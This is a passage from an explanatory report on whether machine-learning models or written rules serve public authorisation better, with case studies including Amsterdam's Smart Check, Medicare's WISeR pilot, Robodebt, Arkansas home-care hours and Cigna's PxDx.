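Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine that used 15 facts, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age. Of those the city consulted, the firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory committee that included welfare recipients, did not. The council persuaded the city to use fewer facts, then in March 2022 called for an end to the experiment. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

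The city first tested the model on earlier applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
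| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests that the model was too quick to flag Dutch ones. If two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, an imperfect model generally can't equalise all of these measures. The city chose to equalise the second, so that people in each group would be equally likely to face a needless investigation. When it applied the same test to its caseworkers, it found the opposite pattern: Dutch applicants and women were more likely to be investigated needlessly.

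To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that deserved investigation counted for more if the applicant had a Western nationality and for less otherwise, and the city did the reverse for cases that did not deserve it. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared. In internal tests the model also seemed to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking applications to investigate. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked for, grew wider.

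In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to using caseworkers, although its own tests had shown that they were biased too.

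The training data probably explain the excess flags. More than half of the past cases in the data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. If half of 1,000 applications deserved investigation, a model that flagged 80% of those and 30% of the rest would make 400 correct flags and 150 wrong ones. If only 70 deserved it, the same model would make 56 correct flags and 279 wrong ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have dealt with this problem, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 132 of 800 women and 108 of 800 men, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if women and men were equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

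Readability helped people outside the project. The Participation Council could object to particular facts, and journalists could invent an applicant and see how the model scored her. But nobody could tell from the model's 15 curves which groups of next year's applicants it would wrongly flag. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register still lists more equal treatment and better performance than staff among Smart Check's advantages, although the entry, *Researchworthiness*, is now marked "out of use". The pilot doesn't show that a black box would have done better, because the city tested only this model on live applications.

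### Rules drafted by language models

A readable model trained on past decisions still inherits their faults. A language model can instead draft rules from the statute or policy itself, for officials to read, test and correct. Ordinary software then applies the approved rules, and the language model takes no part in individual cases. People have so far encoded laws such as the French tax code mostly by hand. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) sees promise in having models do part of this work. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) found that rules drafted by models from policy documents were close to rules written by people.

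An office could also ask a language model to apply the law directly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gave several models the UK's English-language requirement for naturalisation and applicants' details. Every frontier model tested on this requirement answered correctly every time, while the smaller GPT-5-nano was correct 48.8% of the time. Even the models with perfect scores would give an applicant no fixed rule to read or challenge.

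Rules drafted by a model can look plausible and still be wrong. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model from January 2024 turned four short statements into code, and three of the results ran and looked plausible but were incorrect. One, about a satellite, measured distance along the ground, so an object 400 kilometres overhead counted as zero metres away. Newer models do better. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model drafted a rule from a single policy sentence in each of five runs. All five final rules passed six test cases that the model had not seen, three rules at the first attempt and two after the model fixed a punctuation error.

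A single sentence is much simpler than a benefits statute, where rules interact. *Hybrid AI Patterns* also tested which tools could find faults planted in sets of rules. Conventional checking software found every structural fault. When a set of 64 rules included one that could never apply, language models asked to review the set noticed it in only two or three cases out of ten. An office should therefore leave checks for structural faults to the formal methods that Joosten and Montoya García recommend.

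Those methods can't check whether a rule matches the policy's meaning, and a language model is more useful for this. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this on rules about who may open which computer records. The researchers altered 120 rules to cover more than the policy sentence allowed, for example a whole patient record instead of one item in it. A model that compared each rule with its sentence found 109 of the altered rules (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 2.3% of 610 correct rules.

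If the invented office drafted 1,000 rules, 50 of them with errors of this kind, a check that worked equally well would find about 45 of the errors and flag about 22 correct rules by mistake. Reviewers would look at about 67 rules instead of 1,000, but about five wrong ones would get through, and each would affect every patient it covered. To find those, the office would need test cases from people who know the law, with the right answers worked out before the code is run. The patient with weak legs, earlier surgery and a specialist's opinion is one such case.

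## Whether machine learning has delivered the promised gains

A learned model improves on written rules if it catches more invalid requests without flagging more valid ones, or flags fewer valid ones without missing more invalid ones. The worked case assumes that the model does better on both counts. Evidence from real programmes is harder to interpret because few offices that have tried machine learning have published either figure.

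### Why so many flags are wrong

The hand-written rules in the worked case flag 60% of the 5,000 requests that fail the legal test and 15% of the 95,000 that pass it. That makes 17,250 flags, of which 3,000 (17%) are correct. The learned model flags 80% of the failing requests and 5% of the passing ones, which makes 8,750 flags, of which 4,000 (46%) are correct. Even with the learned model, most patients who have to wait for a reviewer are entitled to their treatment.

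This happens because valid requests outnumber invalid ones by 19 to 1, so a small error rate among the valid ones still produces thousands of mistaken flags. Statisticians call the share of flags that are right the *precision*:

precision = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of requests that fail the legal test, s is the share of those that the software flags, and f is the share of valid requests that it flags by mistake. For the model, this gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0475), or 46%. If only 1% of requests failed the test, the precision of the same model would drop to 14%. A similar difference between past and live cases probably explains Smart Check's excess flags in Amsterdam.

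The office also decides how readily the model flags requests. The 500-tree ensemble approves a request when at least 300 trees output "approve". If the office required 350 trees, the software would flag more requests of both kinds, and if it required 250, the software would flag fewer. The table gives invented figures for each setting. As before, reviewers catch every failing request they see but mistakenly refuse one in ten of the passing ones.

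| System | Failing requests flagged | Passing requests flagged | Precision | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3,000 | 14,250 | 17% | 2,000 | 1,425 |
| Model, 250 trees | 3,000 | 1,425 | 68% | 2,000 | about 140 |
| Model, 300 trees | 4,000 | 4,750 | 46% | 1,000 | 475 |
| Model, 350 trees | 4,500 | 11,400 | 28% | 500 | 1,140 |

Moving from 300 trees to 350 would prevent 500 wrongful approvals, but 6,650 more qualifying patients would have to wait, and reviewers would wrongly refuse 665 of them. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which the model can't determine.

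A supplier could correctly advertise the 250-tree setting as four times as precise as the rules, but the office would still approve as many invalid requests as before. A fairer test adjusts both systems until they catch the same number of invalid requests, then compares their mistaken flags. The rules can be adjusted too, for example by requiring four weeks of physiotherapy instead of six, and the office should try that before concluding that it needs a model.

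### Workplace and city inspections

Some of the best field evidence comes from inspections. Inspectorates don't grant permissions, but like authorising bodies they must decide which cases deserve an official's time. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*) studied a programme in which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sent inspectors to workplaces with high injury rates. OSHA allocated some of these inspections at random, so the researchers could compare similar workplaces with and without an inspection. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%.

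They then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by inspecting different workplaces. It could have prevented more than twice as many as it did by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well.

But ranking workplaces by their average number of injuries over several past years would also have captured much of the gain, and that takes only a spreadsheet. Part of the reason is that OSHA had been ranking workplaces by their injury *rate*. Suppose a workshop with 50 employees has 6 injuries and a warehouse with 1,000 employees has 60. The workshop has twice the rate, but if an inspection prevents 9% of injuries at either place, it prevents about half an injury at the workshop and more than five at the warehouse. Averaging over several years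 also helps, because a workplace can have one bad year by chance. OSHA could have written both changes into its rules without machine learning.

These are estimates of what OSHA could have done, and an agency that adopts a better ranking may not follow it. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a pilot in a city inspections department that tried two algorithms, one more sophisticated than the other. Both substantially improved prediction, which again suggests that simple data can be very useful. But the department's decisions didn't improve, so the pilot would have looked like a success only if the city had tested accuracy alone. Inspectors often overrode the recommendations, partly to serve the department's other aims, and their changes didn't lead to better results. Interviews with 55 departments found that all of them left inspectors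 considerable freedom to decide.

### Seafood at the US border

The FDA's import screening is closer to an authorisation system. In 2019 the agency began testing whether machine learning could improve its screening of imported seafood, which relied on the PREDICT rules engine. It trained a model on years of data about past shipments, including some it had refused or examined more closely. According to the FDA, the results suggested that machine learning could almost triple the likelihood of identifying a shipment that posed a risk to public health. The agency ran a second phase at the border in 2021 and announced a third in 2022.

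An "almost triple" detection rate may still leave most flags wrong. If inspectors used to find a dangerous product in one of every 50 shipments they examined, tripling that rate would give three in 50, and the other 47 importers would have waited unnecessarily. The estimate also came from past shipments, and the FDA knows much less about the ones it released without examination. The FDA's 2026 privacy assessment of PREDICT suggests that the pilots have not replaced the rules.

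### How Medicare's WISeR pilot works

Medicare's test of prior authorisation has a much fuller public record. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. It covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including knee operations, skin substitutes for wounds and the kind of spinal injection that the patient in the worked case wants. About 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of the services in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026).

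CMS had some reason to expect that software would help. Its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), which invited companies to take part, cites a Massachusetts insurer that automated approvals for hip and knee procedures and could process 88% of requests in real time. However, the request calls the evidence for this use of technology "nascent".

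The contractors' software may approve a request, but a clinician must review every refusal. The head of Humata Health, the Oklahoma contractor, told Bloomberg Government that the company's computers could approve requests but never refuse them, and that each contractor would run its own proprietary algorithm (*Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*, 2026). Neither he nor CMS would disclose how Humata's works. Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, has said a little more. Its slides for doctors, produced with the Ohio State Medical Association, describe using AI to find specific information in patients' charts (*CMS WISeR Program*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the sorting in each state is done by a learned model rather than by ordinary code or clinicians.

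### How Medicare pays the contractors

Medicare's regular claims contractors receive the cost of their reviews. The WISeR contractors instead receive a share of the spending they avert. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out the calculation, which for a refused request comes to

payment = average past cost of the treatment × (1 − discount) × contractor's share × quality adjustment.

The discount accounts for refusals that would have happened anyway. If the regular contractors used to refuse 3% of claims for a treatment as medically unnecessary, CMS deducts 3%. The quality adjustment reduces the payment if the contractor's decisions are late or inaccurate.

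CMS has some protections against contractors refusing requests just to get paid. It doesn't pay for a refusal that the doctor overturns by resubmitting the request or appealing, and it takes back any money it has already paid. A contractor also earns only one payment however often it refuses the same request, and must pay for each new review itself. But these protections work only if the doctor resubmits or appeals. And the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot, found that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5–10%.

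An example shows why that may be too little. Suppose the average treatment costs $1,000, the discount is 3% and the contractor's share is an illustrative 20%. The contractor then earns $194 for each refusal that stands, or $1.94 million for 10,000 correct refusals. If it also refuses 1,200 patients who qualify, none of them contests the decision, and CMS imposes the full 10% cut, it earns 11,200 × $194 × 0.9, or about $1.96 million, slightly more than before. On these numbers, the cut alone would not deter the contractor, but CMS can also withhold payments or terminate the contract, which would be much stronger threats if its audits found the mistakes. None of the records that CMS has released shows that a contractor refused patients for the money.

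### The first months of the pilot

CMS launched WISeR about six months after announcing it. It changed the payment rules on 23 December 2025, nine days before the launch, and had to clarify the time frame for decisions on 27 February, according to the version history in CMS's guide for contractors. EFF reports that Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software lacked some functions and was not fully tested. CMS kept the launch date, and Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

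Contractors are supposed to answer a request within 72 hours. The records EFF obtained show that they missed this target for a significant number of requests in the early months and left one unanswered for 83 days. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from the Office of Sen. Maria Cantwell, states that the University of Washington's hospitals were waiting an average of 15 to 20 days in April. The report also describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman whose doctor recommended a spinal injection for severe back pain. The contractor refused the request on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the doctor first applied. By then Edgerly had cancelled an anniversary cruise because he could not leave the house.

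Cantwell's office also published a survey of 16 Washington hospitals reporting that a process that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure, Cantwell opposes the pilot, and her report describes the four to eight weeks as the wait for approval in one place and the time to complete the procedure in another.

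CMS has given a very different account, telling members of Congress that contractors decide within a range of less than a day to about three days. In a letter to CMS, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) and other lawmakers pointed out that this figure seems to cover only the contractor's decision. A doctor also needs a tracking number before submitting the claim. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the 72-hour limit applies to the WISeR contractor, and a request sent through the regular Medicare contractor may need extra time in both directions. A contractor could therefore meet its target while the doctor waited much longer.

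### How many requests the contractors refused

According to EFF, two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. In Texas, the contractor Cohere Health initially approved about 62% of requests, which rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. These figures come from Washington Post reporting cited in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), which adds that private Medicare plans often report approving more than 90%.

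In the Texas figures, 38 of every 100 requests did not get immediate approval, and physicians then approved 22 of those 38. If the physicians were right, 58% of the requests held back were valid, which is close to the 54% among requests the learned model flags in the worked case. But the figures cover a short period in one state, and it is unclear how much of the first sorting was done by software or whether the physicians applied the criteria correctly.

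In Ohio, Innovaccer had logged 45,000 cases between May and August. It had dismissed 22%, for example because the treatment was outside the pilot, and was waiting for medical records in another 15%. It also reported approving about 80% of cases. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the 80% presumably refers to cases it had decided. If so, it had decided about 28,000 cases and refused about 5,700.

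A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a contractor is making mistakes, because CMS chose services it thought doctors were overusing, and some doctors new to the authorisation procedure will have left out documents. To find out how many refusals were wrong, CMS would have to ask independent clinicians to judge a random sample of files. It has promised regular audits of whether decisions follow the coverage criteria. In June 2026, DelBene and her colleagues complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data, and asked when it would publish the first audit and how often doctors overturned refusals.

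### The regulators' letters and the contractors' replies

CMS did notice many of the problems. In October 2026 Cohen and Guariglia, in EFF's *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (2026), published more than 800 further pages of its records. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters among them in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors between January and March:

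- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all to doctors or patients, as far as CMS could tell in late February.
- Virtix had sent out blank or incomplete letters, according to complaints from doctors, and CMS wrote that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance.
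- Innovaccer had not opened its online portal by 5 February, although CMS had already given it an extra month. CMS demanded a corrective action plan and threatened to withhold payments.

Genzeon took "full responsibility" and wrote that it had dealt with most causes of the backlog. Zyter said that it had joined about a month after the others, that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews, and that it was meeting the deadlines by 28 February. The released records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

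The letters are evidence of supervision as well as failure, since CMS found the backlogs within weeks and demanded changes. But wrong decisions are harder to spot than missing letters. The letter to Virtix is the only one in which CMS asked whether the decisions themselves were wrong, and it doesn't give an answer. As Hanson notes, the letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care.

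### What Congress has decided so far

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. This let opponents force a vote on repeal that the minority could not block. But in July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up the repeal.

Opponents have also tried to cut off WISeR's funding. In June the Republican-majority House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would ban federal funding for WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running until the law expires on 11 December 2026. Senators were still working on a package to replace that law on 3 December (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund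 Military*). Democrats, who led the attempt to repeal WISeR, take control of both chambers on 3 January.

The outcome could affect many more patients. CMS originally chose treatments that could safely wait, but an internal planning document that EFF obtained lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. A wait of 15 to 20 days would be far more dangerous for some of those patients than for most people with back pain.

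### How much of this the AI caused

WISeR simultaneously introduced a requirement to ask for approval, new companies with new computer systems, a payment for refusals, and AI. Much of what went wrong would probably have happened without the AI, though critics often attribute the results to it.

Any approval requirement creates work and waiting. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who used to drive two and a half hours each way every few months for a spinal injection. In February he learned on arrival that he now needed approval. He had to return about a month later, so one injection took ten hours of driving. A paper form and a human reviewer could have caused the same extra trip.

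Approval requirements can also reduce spending without WISeR's technology. Medicare had already introduced one for certain outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and treatments for varicose veins. Between July and December 2019 it spent $51 million on five of them. Four years later, spending over the same six months was $35 million, or 31% lower, and CMS credits the requirement with part of the drop. CMS also cites an evaluation of an earlier requirement for repeated ambulance trips, which found no increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. This suggests that requiring approval need not harm patients if the system works, but it doesn't show that WISeR is safe, because WISeR covers different treatments.

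The rushed launch explains most of the problems in the letters. Late portals and unsent letters are failures of ordinary software and administration. In Washington, the hospitals complained that Virtix's portal let only the employee who had submitted a request track it, so a case could stall when that person took a day off. The clearest sign comes from Ohio, where Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically at first, yet in March doctors were reporting patients in pain after waiting several weeks. If the company was still following that plan, those patients were waiting for an approval that the software gave to every request.

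AI is a more plausible cause of the refusals, but the evidence doesn't rule out other causes. Virtix's refusals could come from software that misreads charts, from clinicians who interpret the criteria too strictly or trust the software too much, from the payment for refusals, or from doctors who send incomplete files. To tell these apart, CMS would need to record what the software recommended for each request, what the clinician decided, and what an independent clinician thought of the same file. If the software had recommended approval for most of the patients whom clinicians wrongly refused, it would not be the cause of most of those refusals.

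The delays might also have been longer without the AI. Innovaccer received substantially more requests than it had projected, and clinicians might have fallen even further behind without software to search the charts. The waiting times alone are not enough to establish whether the AI helped.

The savings will be just as hard to attribute to WISeR. KFF found that in 2024, skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion Medicare spent nationally on the services WISeR covers. On the day the pilot began, CMS also introduced a fixed national price for skin substitutes, which it expects to reduce spending on them by nearly 90%. If that happened and nothing else changed from 2024, total spending on these services would fall by 75%, to about $3 billion, even if WISeR refused no requests. Comparing spending in the six states before and after January 2026 would therefore make WISeR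 look far more effective than it was.

### The comparison that is still missing

CMS has planned an independent evaluation, and it chose the six states partly because their results would be easy to compare with those of other states served by the same regular contractors. That comparison should account for the new price for skin substitutes, which applies in every state. But the evaluation will compare the whole of WISeR with no WISeR. If spending falls and patients do well, Congress will learn that the package worked, but not whether the AI contributed anything that clinicians with a checklist could not have done.

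No published study appears to compare hand-written rules with a learned model on the same requests in a working authorisation office. Canada's claim that it can assess routine visa files 87% faster seems to compare software with officers working by hand. The study of OSHA's inspections comes closest, and in it a simple average achieved much of the gain.

Rules may do well in health care too. According to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* page, since June 2026 the company has exempted doctors and clinics if it had approved at least 80% of their requests. CMS's original plan suggested 90%. Anyone can read this rule, and doctors can work out whether they meet it. It may also let through some invalid requests from doctors with good records, so its effect on errors would need checking too. An office that compared a learned model only with reviewing every request would miss how much a rule like this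 could achieve.

The invented office could run a proper test by assigning each new request at random to the hand-written rules or the learned model, while keeping the coverage criteria, the reviewers and their pay the same. A panel of doctors would then judge a sample of the files without knowing which system had handled them. In the worked case, invalid requests make up 2.4% of the rules' automatic approvals and 1.1% of the model's. In a sample of 2,000 automatic approvals from each system, the panel should find about 48 invalid requests from the rules and 22 from the model, a gap that chance would rarely produce. One doctor could read all 4,000 files in about 1,330 hours at 20 minutes each, which is less than a working year. The office would also need a sample of flagged requests to measure mistaken flags, and a second doctor to measure how often the experts disagree.

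## Whether rule-based systems were easier to hold to account

Even a model that won this test would make mistakes, and somebody would have to find, explain and correct them. Supporters of written rules expect this to be much easier when people wrote the logic. Six systems that went wrong, or allegedly did, provide evidence on whether it is. Three applied written rules: Australia's Robodebt, a formula for home-care hours in Arkansas, and PxDx, a list that the US health insurer Cigna uses to refuse claims. The other three drew on past cases: Rotterdam's welfare fraud score, the risk model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and nH Predict, a tool that a US insurer has used to plan care after hospital.

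### How Robodebt turned honest claims into debts

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated system that Australia's government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight to the benefits agency, Centrelink, which used it to set their payments. The tax office held separate figures from employers, usually covering a much longer period. As the Federal Court of Australia explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system spread the tax office figure evenly over the fortnights and compared this average with the income the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person could appear to have hidden income and to owe money.

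Take a woman who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year and then loses her job. She claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Her employer has told the tax office that she earned A$26,000, and the system divides that amount by 26.

| Period | Real income per fortnight | Income the system assumes | Income she reports to Centrelink |
|---|---|---|---|
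| First 13 fortnights | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None required (no benefit claimed) |
| Last 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$0 |

All 13 of her honest claims now look false, and she seems to have hidden A$13,000. Suppose her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. The system then calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, even though she owes nothing. The early version also added a 10% recovery fee if she didn't respond, which brings the bill to A$6,435.

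Averaging works only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and very few people on benefits do. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar, analysed the government's data for the later public inquiry. He reported in Austaxpolicy that, among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. More than 80% of the people with variable incomes had periods when their income was over A$200 a fortnight above or below their average.

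For years before Robodebt, Centrelink had compared its records with the tax office's. According to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), this produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. They could require employers to supply pay records. Under the new system, the department planned about 783,000 interventions in one year. It stopped asking employers for pay records and left recipients to find payslips that could be several years old. If recipients didn't provide them, the software filled the gaps with averages.

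### Why Robodebt lasted more than four years

People could see what was wrong without reading any code. Deanna Amato, who brought the test case that ended the practice, had worked full-time for six months before claiming a student benefit. She told the inquiry it was "really obvious" that the government had averaged her income over the whole year. Victoria Legal Aid raised an equally simple legal objection in its submissions, arguing that the Social Security Act did not make the financial year a relevant period.

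Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, had accepted this kind of objection long before. In March 2017 he ruled that averaging was an unlawful basis for a debt, and he reached the same conclusion four more times that year. But he heard these cases at the tribunal's first tier, where hearings are private and decisions stay unpublished, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. A ruling could cancel one person's debt without anyone else learning why. In an interview published as the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister in the next government complained that his predecessors had neither appealed against such rulings nor changed the policy.

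The Ombudsman's office, which investigates complaints about the government, examined the rules. In April 2017 Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, said he was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. He was right in a narrow sense, because the software divided correctly. He also warned that averaging could overstate the debts of people with irregular work, and he recommended clearer letters and more help with finding evidence. But the main fault was that the program didn't follow the Act, which required income for each fortnight rather than an average.

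A reader of the rules could find that fault only by comparing them with the statute, as in the conformity check that Joosten and Montoya García recommend. The Ombudsman's office apparently had doubts about the scheme's legality but left them out of its reports, according to Carney (2026) in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation, and that another had misled a department while it was preparing the original proposal for Cabinet.

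The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling. By then, according to the Federal Court, it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government promised to refund that money and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. The court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

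Once the government admitted the fault, it could work out which debts were affected. The court declared a debt invalid if it relied solely on averaging, with no other evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The class action also included about 202,000 people whose debts came from payslips, bank statements and similar records, and the court could separate them from the rest.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

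Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled and frail older people with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Until 2016, nurses visited people at home and decided how many hours of care they needed. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that the federal government approved a new version of the programme on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with "an objective tool". The state chose a formula called Resource Utilization Groups. An assessor records answers about a person's health and abilities, and the software uses them to place the person in a group, which determines their hours. Researchers had used statistics to design the groups, but Arkansas ran the formula as fixed, coded rules.

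The programme served about 8,800 people. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, told KHOZ that about half of those eligible had their hours cut (*Lawsuit for in-home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*). In an earlier case, disabled recipients alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The state replied that the new assessment was more objective and that many people had gained hours. But recipients pointed out that the state couldn't produce figures for either increases or cuts, according to IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*.

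The lawsuits revealed two mistakes in the software. A vendor had installed a version of the formula that left out problems caused by diabetes. The software also handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people incorrect hours, mostly too few. Both were ordinary programming errors that a programmer could correct once someone pointed them out. But recipients who were told only their new number of hours had no way to detect them. Their lawyers had to go to court to make the state and the formula's designer explain the calculations.

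The formula also had a weakness that was not a coding mistake. Its results reportedly varied wildly after small changes in the answers, according to the AI Incident Database. This can easily happen when software sorts people into groups, because one different answer may move a person into a group with far fewer hours.

The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports that a judge blocked the formula in May 2018 on a separate ground, finding that the department had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it. The department then passed an emergency rule to carry on. When the judge held it in contempt, the state's supreme court overturned his finding by five votes to two, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. A procedural victory could therefore require the state to announce its formula properly but not to fix the code.

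### Cigna's list of tests and diagnoses

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is simpler still. For each test and treatment, staff listed the diagnoses that Cigna would accept as grounds for payment. If a doctor bills for one with a diagnosis that isn't on its list, the software marks the claim for refusal. A doctor employed by Cigna then signs the refusal. Former employees told ProPublica, which investigated the system with The Capitol Forum, that these doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

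According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At the invented office's rate of 20 minutes a file, the same claims would have taken 100,000 hours.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay because the test was "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and the company paid.

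Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more refused claims a year and save about $2.4 million. At that appeal rate, nearly 17,000 of those refusals would go unchallenged each year, whether or not they were right.

Cigna disputes this account, calling the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system exists to speed up payment for routine tests and denied that its doctors refuse claims without examining them. The Hospitalist reports that patients have sued the company in California, alleging that it fails to give claims the thorough review that state rules require. If the reporting is right, the fault is easy to describe: the company treated a missing entry on a list as a medical judgement about a patient. But patients couldn't see the list,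 and journalists learned how it worked only because insiders talked and documents leaked.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud score

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by the risk that they were breaking the rules, and used the ranking to choose whom to investigate. The consultancy Accenture had built the first version. The model used hundreds of decision trees to combine 315 pieces of information about each person, and the city had trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations. The information included age, sex, command of Dutch, and caseworkers' impressions of how people looked and behaved.

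Rotterdam's audit office warned in 2021 that the model might produce biased results, and the city suspended it that year. In 2023, Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published a more detailed test. Rotterdam had been unusually willing to disclose its code, but the code showed how to train the model, not what the model had learned, so the journalists also needed the trained model and the data behind it. With these they could invent a welfare recipient, change one fact about her and compare the two scores. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch tended to raise a person's score.

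Some of the faults were obvious from the list of inputs. People could object to the use of a caseworker's opinion of someone's appearance without understanding decision trees. The effect of being a woman was harder to trace because it came from many trees at once and depended on the other facts about her. The journalists could measure this effect across a group of people, but could not point to a single line for a programmer to correct. If Rotterdam had deleted sex from the inputs and retrained the model, it would have had to test the new one again. The city stopped using the model instead of repairing it.

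### The Dutch childcare benefits model

Parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 until the end of the decade, the tax authority used a learned model to score applications for the risk of errors or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials received no explanation of the scores.

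Parents, their lawyers, journalists and members of parliament spent years uncovering how the tax authority had treated families. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. To reach that conclusion, the regulator needed to know the model's inputs, which it had the legal power to find out, but it did not need to follow the model's calculations.

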